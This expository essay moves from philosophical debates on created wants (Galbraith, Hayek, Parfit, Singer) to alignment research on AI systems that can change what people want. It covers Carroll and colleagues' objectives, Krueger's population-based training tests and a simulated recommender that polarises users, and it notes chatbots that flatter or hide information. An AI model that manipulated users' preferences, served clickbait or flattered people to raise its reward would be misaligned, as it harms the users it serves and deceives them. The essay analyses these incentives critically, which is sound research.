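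Galbraith had no objection to strange or frivolous wants. If demons gave a man a passion each morning for silk shirts or orange squash, he wrote, it would make sense to find him the goods. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and every purchase stirred them to greater efforts, he might be better off with fewer demons. Galbraith thought production creates wants passively, when people see what their neighbours have, and actively, through advertising. He formally concluded only that economists can't assume people are better off when production is higher, because they may have more wants to satisfy. Elsewhere in the chapter he went further, claiming that wants which advertising can create are "not very urgent", since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food.

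Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961) that other people's activities do create most wants, but that this does not make the wants unimportant. He thought the only innate wants were probably for food, shelter and sex. Nobody wanted literature before it existed, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen was not "original with" him. Schools deliberately try to give children a taste for literature, and even employ writers to help. Hayek argued that if wants were unimportant because other people had created them, literature would be unimportant too.

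These examples refute Galbraith's stronger claim, but not a narrower point about evidence. A purchase is normally some evidence that a product is good for the buyer, who could have spent the money on something else. It is much weaker evidence if the seller could have made the buyer want anything it sold, because the buyer would then have bought the product whether or not it was any good.

Hayek replied that sellers don't have that much power. Each producer is one influence among many, and consumers choose between competing offers and learn from one another. He conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity". The strength of Galbraith's argument therefore depends on how much control the supplier has. A cereal company competing with dozens of others has little. A recommender has more because it chooses everything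 a person sees on a site, though the person can still leave.

Galbraith also described a humanitarian who keeps asking passers-by to fund hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking over pedestrians with his car to keep the beds full. A pedestrian with a broken leg needs a bed urgently no matter who broke the leg, so the origin of a want doesn't determine how much it matters to satisfy it now. It is harder to say when creating a want and then satisfying it does good overall. The doctor has done no good by breaking a leg and then treating it, but a teacher who gives a pupil a taste for Austen and then lends her the novels does seem to have done some good.

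### Parfit's addictive drug

One way to answer is to add up a person's satisfied desires. Parfit (1984) calls theories that do this *summative* in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. In these theories, each fulfilled desire counts as a positive number and each unfulfilled one as a negative number, with larger numbers for stronger desires, and the best life has the highest total.

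Parfit tests these theories with an imaginary drug. Someone who knows you hold a summative theory offers to improve your life by injecting you with the drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but becomes very painful if you don't fulfil it within an hour. You will have ample supplies, so this will never happen. The injections are also neither pleasant nor painful, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now.

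You would presumably rather not become an addict, and would later regret having become one. But these wishes may be much weaker than the desire you have each morning. Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 10, and the wish not to be an addict has a strength of 3 and is counted every day. Each day then adds 10 − 3 = 7 to the total, and a year adds 2,555. On a summative theory, the injection has benefited you greatly, and would have benefited you more if it had caused a stronger craving.

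Parfit finds it implausible that your life is better in his example, where the only benefit is that your desires are satisfied. If it is no better, then a larger sum of satisfied desires doesn't by itself make a life better. The example doesn't show that the novels Hayek discusses do no good, because people also enjoy reading them.

Parfit shows that ignoring desires people would rather not have doesn't solve the problem. Someone in great pain strongly wants it to stop and would rather not have that desire. Ignoring the desire would imply that the pain isn't bad for them.

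He prefers to count only *global* preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. When you decide that you don't want a life of addiction, you have already taken the morning cravings into account, so they don't count again. This works in the drug example because you would prefer not to be an addict whether or not you had become one.

### The moral ledger

Other philosophers avoid Parfit's result by giving no credit for satisfying a want that didn't have to exist. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), Fehige argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference. This view, which he calls *antifrustrationism*, implies that we should try to reduce the number of frustrated preferences, and that adding satisfied ones does no good.

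Singer (2011) reached a similar view in *Taking Life*, a chapter of *Practical Ethics*, while answering a challenge from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Singer was then a preference utilitarian, judging actions by how well they satisfy everyone's preferences. Hart asked why, on that theory, it would be wrong to kill someone who wants to live if new preferences could be created to replace the frustrated ones.

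Singer replied that satisfying an existing preference is good, but that creating one in order to satisfy it is a "package deal" that needs separate assessment. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there will be plenty of water. We may take a walk before a good dinner to work up an appetite, but only because we already want the extra pleasure. He suggested thinking of a new, unsatisfied preference as a debit in a moral ledger, which satisfying the preference merely cancels.

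On this debit view, each morning's craving for Parfit's drug counts as −10, and the injection brings it back to 0. Your frustrated wish not to be an addict still counts as −3, so the drug makes your life worse.

A third possibility is to judge a created want by the preferences the person had before acquiring it. The table compares the three views for a created want of strength 1 that is later satisfied. The first two score columns count only the new want, while the last counts only the person's earlier preference about acquiring it.

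| The want someone creates and satisfies | Adding view | Debit view | Earlier preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry, for a pupil who hoped to come to like it | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Poetry, for a pupil who had never thought about it | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| The drug, for someone who didn't want to be an addict | +1 | 0 | −1 |

If the supplier creates a want and then fails to satisfy it, the adding view and the debit view both assign a value of −1. They differ only in the value they assign to satisfying the want, which is what a supplier would cite to justify creating it.

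Judging a new want by the person's earlier preferences distinguishes the willing pupil from the unwilling addict, but it gives a teacher no credit for interesting a child in something the child had never thought about. It does protect what people already care about. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Arneson about manipulating a person's desires so that they abandon their attachments. If new satisfied desires can make up for lost ones, the manipulation may leave the person better off. The manipulation looks worse on views that favour satisfying existing preferences but are neutral about creating satisfied ones.

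### Whether a satisfied life is worth anything

The main objection to the debit view is that it seems to leave nothing good in a life of satisfied wants. McMahan (2025), in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?*, points out that people begin life with no desires and acquire all of them later. If satisfying a desire only brings someone back to neutral, and what is good for people depends only on their desires, then nobody's life ever rises above neutral. Every unsatisfied desire pulls it below neutral, so no life could be worth living.

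Singer saw part of this problem himself. Even a very happy child will have some wishes that nobody can satisfy. If those leave a small debit in the ledger, then "it would have been better if none of us had been born". He compared a universe without any conscious life with one containing billions of people who enjoy love, meaningful work and great music but can't satisfy all their desires, and thought the second was obviously better.

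His solution was to accept that some things have value that doesn't depend on preferences, and he suggested pleasure, love, friendship, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty. This explains why it can be worth creating a taste for novels, which bring pleasure, but not a craving for Parfit's drug, which doesn't. But the benefit then comes from reading the novels rather than from satisfying the want, and someone has to decide which experiences are valuable.

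Singer admitted that he didn't know how to weigh these goods against what people want. McMahan thinks this difficulty brings back Hart's problem. If the happiness in a new person's life can outweigh that person's frustrated desires, then enough happiness in new lives could outweigh an existing person's desire to go on living. By the same reasoning, enough pleasure could outweigh someone's wish not to have their tastes changed.

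McMahan proposes applying the debit view only to some desires, using a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A *conditional* desire, such as the desire for a drink of water usually is, matters only if the person is going to stay alive. A *categorical* desire, such as an ambition to finish a book might be, gives someone a reason to stay alive. McMahan accepts that satisfying a conditional desire may only avoid something bad, but thinks that developing and satisfying a categorical one makes a life better. People keep satisfying their categorical desires, so they need new ones for their lives to continue going well.

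This seems to give the right answer about Parfit's drug, because the morning craving is not something to live for. It helps less with more ambitious kinds of influence. A cult may give a recruit a purpose she would live for, and then satisfy it every day. Her desire is categorical, but it's not obvious that the cult has done her any good by creating it.

### Removing wants that are hard to satisfy

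The debit view gives a supplier no credit for creating wants, but it can reward removing them. Zinke notes in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that one can satisfy more preferences by changing the world to fit the preferences or by changing the preferences to fit the world.

Changing someone's preferences is sometimes right. Zinke imagines a teenager who longs to be a pop star but sings terribly, and lessons won't help. Her parents could try to interest her in painting or sport. In another example, a couple can afford only one honeymoon, but one wants to go to the mountains and the other to the sea. A friend might reasonably try to change one of their minds.

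Zinke then imagines a preference adjustment machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives them the strongest possible preferences for whatever is true. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the person will passionately want it to be even. On the adding view, nothing could do more good than this machine. On the debit view, the preferences about fish add no value, but the machine still gives the person's life the highest possible score because no unsatisfied preferences remain to count against it.

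Zinke suggests satisfying people's actual preferences first and changing them only when that is impossible. This rule would allow the parents to help their daughter but would keep people out of the machine. She doubts that anyone who values only satisfied preferences can justify the rule. It seems to be based on the idea that people should shape their own preferences.

### Asking whether the person stands by the want

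Endorsement tests are meant to determine whether a want that other people helped create is still the person's own. A want passes if the person would stand by it after learning how it arose.

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a related test in a paper collected in Fehige and Wessels's *Preferences* (1998). He considered a preference open to rational criticism if vividly reflecting on the facts would change it. Reflection might reveal that the preference came from a false belief, a temporary mood, an unusual experience or a teacher's suggestions. Brandt also noted that people come to want things they have repeatedly encountered alongside something pleasant. Someone who wants a cereal because its advertisements show happy families might lose interest after realising this, but a reader who learns that her school deliberately gave her a taste for Austen will probably keep reading Austen's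 novels.

Testing whether a want would survive the person learning where it came from can give a different result from testing whether the person would approve of having it. The craving for Parfit's drug might survive any amount of such information, but it fails the test of approval because the addict would still regret having it.

But whoever creates a want may also be able to create approval of it. Zinke considers the objection that changing someone's preferences violates their *higher-order* preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. She replies that the higher-order preferences can be changed first, so that the person no longer objects by the time the lower ones change. If Parfit's drug also made people glad to be addicted, an addict could know exactly what the drug had done to her and sincerely approve of it.

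Parfit's global preferences don't clearly rule this out. He discusses someone who can go to a party or stay home and read *King Lear*, and who would never regret either choice. If this person would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have read the play, Parfit says the play gives him the better evening. By this reasoning, someone who would be mildly glad to have avoided the drug, but overjoyed to have taken it, has a better life as an addict. The supplier can therefore pass the test by strengthening the drug's effect on her opinions.

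Requiring a person's approval beforehand would block the drug, but it would also block poetry lessons for a pupil who is sure that poetry is boring and who may later be grateful for them. Anyone who designs a formal objective for an agent that can change people's preferences faces the same choice between earlier and later judgments.

If Hayek was right about where wants come from, the pupil's earlier dislike of poetry also came from other people. It matters more whether she can form an opinion that the person influencing her doesn't control. A pupil can compare her teacher's view of Austen with those of her friends, critics and other novelists. If her teacher had shaped all of their opinions too, the pupil's approval would be no better evidence than a purchase from a seller who can make people want anything.

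## Theory: objectives when the agent can change what people want

If an agent can change people's preferences, its objective has to rely on somebody's judgment, and the same person may judge differently before and after the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that easing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is sincerely satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

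Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of agents that can change what people want and used it to compare eight objectives. They found that each one either rewards influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that the agent can often do nothing useful.

### A reward function for every state of mind

The standard model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. The *dynamic-reward* version adds the person's *cognitive state*, θ (theta), which covers anything that affects how they judge the agent's behaviour, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the world. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, which can score any action, even one the agent takes while the person is in a different cognitive state. For instance,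 a sober man can have views about what a barman should serve him when he is drunk.

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy videos or do nothing. Bob doesn't want the videos and scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further video at +100. If the system stops showing them, his original preferences return. Suppose he scores being left alone at 0. If the system keeps showing him videos and adds up the scores he gives at each step, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. Showing him videos therefore gives a higher total than leaving him alone from the third step on.

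No policy is best by both Bobs' standards. The original Bob thinks the system should never show him the videos, even if he somehow becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob thinks it should always show them, even to his old self. Three videos in a row score −300 if the original Bob judges them all and +300 if the converted Bob does. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

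They then give another example with the same structure. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100. The workout gives her energy, and energetic Diana scores nudges at +100, including the ones she gets when she is tired. Many people who would object to converting Bob would approve of nudging Diana. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the two cases are mathematically identical, so an objective that depends only on the mathematics must yield the same recommendation in both.

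An objective built only from people's scores, and from how those scores change, can't distinguish between helping someone and manufacturing a want. That distinction requires some further fact, such as whether the videos are false. A designer could add such facts to the model, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could include all the relevant ones for something as open-ended as a social media feed.

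### When changing someone pays

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a do-nothing policy, which has the difficulties of any inaction baseline. The *natural evolution* of θ is the set of courses it might take under that policy, with their probabilities. A policy *influences* the person if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every best policy under it does so:

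P(course of θ | best policy) ≠ P(course of θ | do nothing), for every best policy

This definition includes influence that is only a side effect. A recommender rewarded only for being unpredictable would do best by picking articles at random. If those articles happened to shift readers' tastes, the objective would create an influence incentive under this definition, even though the score doesn't depend on anyone's tastes. Under the causal-diagram test behind path-specific objectives, this would not count as an incentive.

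Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about agents whose objective is the sum of the scores a person gives over time. It covers deterministic settings with two cognitive states, where the person cannot change back. If the agent can get a higher long-run average score from the changed person than from the unchanged one, then changing the person is the best policy over a long enough horizon.

This is because the agent gives up reward once to make the change, then gains reward every day afterward. Suppose a reader's scores average 5 a day now and would average 6 after a change that requires the site to give up 60 points. The site recovers those points after 60 days, so an agent with a longer horizon will make the change. If the gain were only a tenth of a point a day, recovering them would take 600 days. The theorem applies whether the reader comes to prefer poetry or conspiracy theories.

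### Why a shorter horizon is no cure

Short horizons can lead a recommender to serve clickbait, though the theorem seems to favor them and Krueger and colleagues had argued for keeping such systems myopic. Suppose a reader who trusts a news site scores an ordinary article at 5 and clickbait at 7. After clickbait, the disillusioned reader scores the next item at 1, whatever it is. A myopic recommender serves clickbait because 7 is more than 5. A recommender that counts two steps starts with an ordinary article, because two ordinary articles total 10, while starting with clickbait totals only 8. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

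Even so, because nothing after the second step counts, the best two-step plan is an ordinary article followed by clickbait, which gets 12. A recommender that makes a new two-step plan every day never serves the clickbait, because the clickbait is always planned for the next day, whereas a recommender with a fixed end date serves it on the last day.

The same kind of influence can also be worthwhile at some horizons but not at shorter or longer ones. In one constructed example, an agent gets 1 point per step for leaving a person alone. If it sets out to change the person, it loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then gets 9 points on the third and one point less on each step after that. Changing the person is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 to make the agent safer would create an incentive to do so. Other kinds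 of influence become worthwhile at different horizons, so lengthening a recommender's horizon to discourage clickbait might give it an incentive to foster addiction.

It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose videos by how long it predicted the user would keep watching in that session. Each choice was myopic, but the prediction depended on what the user and the recommender would do for the rest of the session. If engineers repeatedly retrain the predictor on data from its latest version, each round moves the system towards the policy that a long-horizon learner would find. Carroll and colleagues argue that, with accurate enough predictions, the system eventually reaches that policy. They add that predictions on real platforms are less accurate and that conditions keep changing, so nobody knows how close real systems get to it.

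### Eight ways to choose the judge

Another test case is adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him. If it does, he will find that he hates a poet's life.

The table shows what an agent would do in each case under the eight objectives. Where several policies tie for best, the table lists the least desirable one, as Carroll and colleagues do.

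| Objective | Whose standards score each step | Bob | Derek | The trusting reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Ordinary news, with clickbait on the last step |
| Final | The person's at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step | Ordinary news |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
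| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the agent | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that step, with influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Ordinary news |
| Myopic | The person's now, for one step only | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Privileged | Whichever the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
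| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Ordinary news |

A column for Diana would match Bob's exactly, with "nudges her" in place of "converts him".

The *real-time* objective assumes that each moment should be judged by the preferences the person has at the time. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning roughly follow it, since clicks reflect what users want when they click. The objective favours converting Bob, and it can also favour influence that every version of a person opposes. Suppose someone initially scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, but after being influenced scores being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. Both versions would rather be left alone. But the agent earns 20 points a step after the first by constantly influencing the person, and only 5 a step by leaving them alone, so it influences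 them.

A defender of the real-time objective could reply that, if Bob's scores are right, he is better off converted, and that if he isn't, the original Bob should have scored the first video much lower than −100. Carroll and colleagues answer that the original Bob could then exaggerate his disapproval until it outweighed the scores of all the later videos, the converted Bob could exaggerate his approval in return, and the escalation would never end. Adding the scores also assumes that both Bobs use the same scale, which is contested.

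The *final* objective lets the person judge everything in hindsight, on the grounds that people's views generally improve with time. It ignores their earlier standards, so the agent gains by turning the person into someone who will be satisfied. In Derek's case, the best policy pushes him into poetry at every step but the last and then lets him give it up. The Derek who judges is then the one who admires poets. Training chatbots on human ratings somewhat resembles this objective, because people rate a response after reading it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chatbots flatter people or hide information from them.

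### Honouring what people wanted at the start

The *initial* objective scores everything by the person's standards at the start, so the agent gets no credit for satisfying new ones. The agent can still have a reason to change those standards, because getting what someone wants may require turning them into a different person. Ambitious Derek scores being a poet highly, so the agent makes him one and keeps him one, even though the poet he becomes scores every step at −10. Carroll and colleagues point out that the agent would do the same if −10 were replaced with any other number, however low.

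In a stranger example, a man drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. An agent can satisfy his original wish by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. He then drinks two units a day, but he is worried and thinks he is drinking too little.

The initial objective fails with clickbait for a simpler reason. The trusting reader scores clickbait at 7, so the agent counts 7 for every piece it serves, even after the reader becomes disillusioned.

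The initial objective can also cause *lock-in*, where an agent keeps someone's preferences from changing as they otherwise would. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him the videos, and if he loses interest by chance, it will convert him again. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences might likewise encourage unhealthy ways of thinking that the patient would have come to question. Periodically asking people what they want may not help, because someone whose preferences the system has locked in will give the same answer.

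Carroll and colleagues describe how this could happen in *Overcooked*, a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player. They imagine a player who enjoys either putting onions in pots or delivering soup, and who comes to like whichever job he does more. Each soup takes three onions but only one delivery, so a player who likes onions has more to enjoy. If the player prefers deliveries, a robot with the real-time objective has a reason to block the plates until he gives up and learns to like onions. A robot with the initial objective has a reason to stop him from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when adding one would raise the team's score, in case he comes to like it.

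The *natural shifts* objective is meant to avoid lock-in by using the standards the person would have developed without the agent. Carroll and colleagues consider path-specific objectives related to it. The natural shifts objective doesn't help Derek, who would have remained ambitious if the agent had left him alone. It also doesn't stop clickbait if the alternative is ordinary news. The reader would then have kept trusting the site, so the agent scores clickbait by the standards of a reader who still trusts it. The objective also gives the agent no reason to help people improve on the standards they would have reached anyway.

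The *constrained* objective uses real-time scores but permits only policies that leave the natural evolution of θ unchanged. This rules out influence by definition, including most of what a tutor or therapist does. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only permitted policy is to do nothing.

An agent with the *myopic* objective does not plan for the long term, but it still serves clickbait. The *privileged* objective uses one set of standards that the designer considers correct, such as what the person would want if they knew more and thought faster. If the designer chooses the right standards, nothing is wrong with the result. But the designer has to know which version of Bob to trust, and even then the agent may change the person into someone with other standards, as it does if the designer trusts ambitious Derek.

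### Improvement by every standard

Carroll and colleagues proposed their eighth objective, *ParetoUD*, for designers who want some influence but don't want to decide which standards are legitimate. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy π has this property if every reward function the person could come to have scores it at least as high as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(do nothing), for every reachable θ

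Here EU_θ(π) is the total score that the person in cognitive state θ would expect to give the policy. Among the policies that pass, the agent must choose a *Pareto efficient* one, meaning no other passing policy scores higher by one standard without scoring lower by another.

In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can encourage either career or do nothing, which leaves Taylor stuck. A future Taylor who cooks would prefer cooking, and one who teaches would prefer teaching, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore permits the system to encourage either career and forbids it to do nothing. This doesn't require comparing the cook's enthusiasm with the teacher's, but it also doesn't determine which career to encourage.

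This works because all the possible Taylors agree about the worst outcome. In Bob's case, the original Bob rejects every policy that shows him videos, so the system is only allowed to leave him alone. Unfortunately, Diana's trainer is only allowed to leave her alone too. A policy is ruled out if it is unacceptable by even one standard that some policy could lead the person to adopt, whether or not the person ever adopts it. A more persuasive system can bring about more standards, so more of its policies may be ruled out, even if it would never use its powers. For example, a tutor who could turn a pupil into someone who hates learning would be allowed to teach only if that hypothetical person would approve.

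In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that doing nothing always passes the test and that ParetoUD would often recommend it in practice, which makes alignment trivial. This overstates the problem with the definition, since Pareto efficiency rules out doing nothing whenever some policy is better by one standard and no worse by any other. But it is fair to predict that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing for systems that deal with contested tastes and opinions. Carroll and colleagues concede that ParetoUD is too conservative for many settings, and suggest that if no action passes, the designer should reconsider building the system.

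### People change their answers anyway

The model assumes that the designer knows every θ and how each one leads to others. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how steady people's judgments are when no agent is trying to influence them. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three valid sessions departed from their usual answer to a repeated case 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the case. They changed their answers more often when the case involved more trade-offs between the patients.

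Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time, considering fewer facts about the patients. Others' choices seemed to vary at random, perhaps because they were tired or distracted. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow considered changes of mind and ignore random variation, but that it can't distinguish the two by looking only at people's choices.

People's answers often change without any influence from the system, which makes influence hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues count any departure from the natural evolution of preferences as influence, but an auditor would have to detect that departure among the ordinary changes. The ordinary changes also complicate the objectives. If Diana told her trainer on Monday to push her and on Tuesday to leave her alone, the system would have to determine whether she had changed her mind or was just tired.

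### Limits on how a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran accept that systems will influence people and propose five constraints on how they do it. A system should

- avoid setting people's short-term wants against their longer-term values
- produce outcomes that people endorse on reflection
- limit how far and how fast it shifts their preferences
- avoid making their factual beliefs less accurate
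- keep their options open when it is unsure what they want.

Their constraint on factual beliefs could distinguish Bob from Diana if the conspiracy theories are false and the benefits of exercise are real, because it uses a fact about the world that the scores leave out. It doesn't help in Derek's case, since he needn't be mistaken about anything.

Kanwal and Tran's test of reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final objective. It relies on whether people approve under the preferences they have at the end, so a thoroughly converted Bob would approve. The limit on influence would have to stop the system from converting him. At each step, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline policy, and they cap both the distance at any one step and the total over time.

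Using expected preferences can hide large shifts. If a system is equally likely to push someone to the far left or the far right, the average stays in the centre and the measured distance can be zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition would catch this because it compares the probabilities of the different courses, not just their average. A cap also doesn't remove the incentive to change preferences, because the system can still make whichever change raises its score most, up to the limit.

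Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline and the size of the caps to the designer. They suggest that the right baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, since helping that person may require changing those preferences a lot. Their proposal is a sketch that they haven't tested on a working system.

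Other researchers doubt that preferences should be the target at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. Bob's case gives this view some support, because the best reason not to convert him may be that the videos are false, however strongly he feels about them before or after the conversion.

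### Asking people how they want to change

In Carroll and colleagues' model, Bob can score the videos but not becoming a conspiracy theorist. They list this as a limitation and suggest letting people score changes from one reward function to another. Bob could then say that he doesn't want to be converted, and Diana could say that she wants her trainer to push her when she is tired, so the two cases would no longer be identical.

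Such higher-order preferences are also called *meta-preferences*. For example, many people would rather not end up in a filter bubble, where they see only what they already agree with. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, proposes that personalised models learn meta-preferences alongside ordinary preferences. Gârbacea also warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users' wants to suit its own objective, then appears to serve those wants.

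To protect Bob, an objective that uses these answers has to treat his refusal as a veto rather than add it to the total. Suppose he scores being converted at −1,000, on top of the −100 for the first video. If the system adds this score to the total, it breaks even after 12 videos and comes out ahead from the 13th. The horizon theorem's reasoning still applies, because Bob's objection counts only once while the converted Bob's approval keeps recurring.

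A veto rule must specify whether a person's present or later wishes count. If the system goes by what people say now, it will respect Bob's refusal, but also that of a committed conspiracy theorist who never wants to change back. If it goes by what they say later, it has a reason to change their meta-preferences first, as Zinke's argument about higher-order preferences suggests. Diana has a similar problem on a smaller scale. She might tell her trainer on Sunday to ignore her protests, then tell it she takes this back on Monday evening, when she is tired and on the couch.

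## Simulated recommender systems that change their users

In a simulation, researchers can give recommenders an incentive to change their users, train different learners, and see which ones act on the incentive. Krueger and colleagues began this line of work with two very small tests and a simulated news site.

### Two tests with a second way to score

In both tests, a learner can improve its score either as intended or by changing what it will face later. It passes if it uses only the intended way.

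In the first test, the learner guesses two numbers at every step, and its loss is the squared error of each guess. The numbers are random with an average of 0, so the best guess for each is 0. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the first number, the second number will be exactly 0 on the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always guesses 0 loses 1 + 1 = 2 points a step on average. A learner that always guesses just over 0.5 for the first number loses about 1.25 on it but nothing on the second, because its first guess has made the second number predictable.

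The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting now gets the learner half a point more than cooperating, whatever it did last time. But cooperating now adds a full point to its next reward, so a learner that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −1/2. The designers want a myopic learner, which should defect. They count cooperation as a failure because it corresponds to a recommender giving up clicks today to make its user more profitable tomorrow.

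Ordinary myopic learners almost always passed both tests.

### Copying the best performers

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which periodically replaced the worst-scoring 20 per cent of learners with copies of the best. Many populations of learners now failed. They failed more often when copying was more frequent and when the population was larger, since a larger population is more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner.

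The procedure compares learners by their reward on the last step before copying. By then, a habitual cooperator is getting 0 and a habitual defector is getting −1/2, so the cooperator gets copied. Cooperators can win this comparison even when copying happens after every step. In one worked example, five learners are all cooperating when one starts to defect. It gets 1/2 and is copied once. On the next step it gets −1/2, because its own previous move was to defect, and it drops to the bottom of the ranking, so defection never spreads beyond two learners.

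The copying might cause these failures by favouring cooperators, either because it evaluates learners over a longer period or because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago and is receiving the benefit. Krueger and colleagues tested each explanation separately. They first replaced the copying with a method that adjusted learners to raise their total reward over an interval. This produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, which supports the first explanation.

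To test the second, they used *Q-learning* without any copying, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. If the previous move were equally likely to be either one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the learner would defect. But a learner's moves come in runs. Cooperation mostly follows cooperation and gets 0, while defection mostly follows defection and gets −1/2. The two estimates can therefore end up nearly equal, and the learner keeps returning to cooperation because it credits its current action with the effects of its earlier ones.

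In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues plotted, the Q-learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It failed to learn to defect in 10 of 30 runs. These failures occurred only when they gave the learner an invented memory of defecting twice in a row and started it as though it had just cooperated. Without that start, it always learned to defect. The failures did persist in runs of 50,000 steps.

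### Swapping contexts

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, in which the designer runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy at each step. A learner that cooperates still gives up half a point, but the full point goes to whichever learner arrives next. Cooperating therefore lowers a learner's score relative to its rivals', so the copying procedure no longer favours cooperation.

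Swapping brought cooperation in the small tests close to the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Swapping also corrected the Q-learner's behaviour in every run, because another learner had made the previous move in each new copy. The objective was the same throughout. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the objective specifies only the ends, and the choice of training method partly determines the means.

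### The simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site, which Farquhar and colleagues later used to test path-specific objectives. At each step, a user of one of ten types arrives, and the recommender predicts what the user will click and puts an article at the top of the page. The user's type then becomes more or less loyal to the site, depending on how much it likes that article, and more loyal types visit more often. The type's interest in that kind of article also rises, and its other interests fall to compensate.

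Krueger and colleagues trained groups of 20 recommenders, with and without copying the most accurate ones every ten steps, and repeated the experiment 20 times. With copying, the recommenders became accurate faster. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the site.

A more accurate recommender might change its users more just because it shows them more of what they already like, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Above 60 per cent accuracy, recommenders trained with copying changed their users more than those trained without it, but at low accuracy they changed them less. Only fairly good recommenders seem to have been able to find the incentive that the copying revealed. If this holds more widely, developers can't learn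 much about strong models by testing weak ones.

The results held as long as the simulation started with about equal numbers of each type of user and loyalty changed faster than interests.

Context swapping failed on the news site. Combined with copying, it had no noticeable effect on how fast or how far users changed, and without copying it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues say this is because the copies of the site become different over time, so a good recommendation in one may be bad in another. In the small tests, by contrast, the right behaviour was the same in every copy. Real audiences also differ, so a platform that rotated its recommenders among them would probably have the same problem.

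### Polarising users to satisfy them later

A recommender with a long horizon can reveal the incentive without an outer procedure. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained one to show each simulated user 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources, and rewarded it for each click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Each article from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to 75 per cent.

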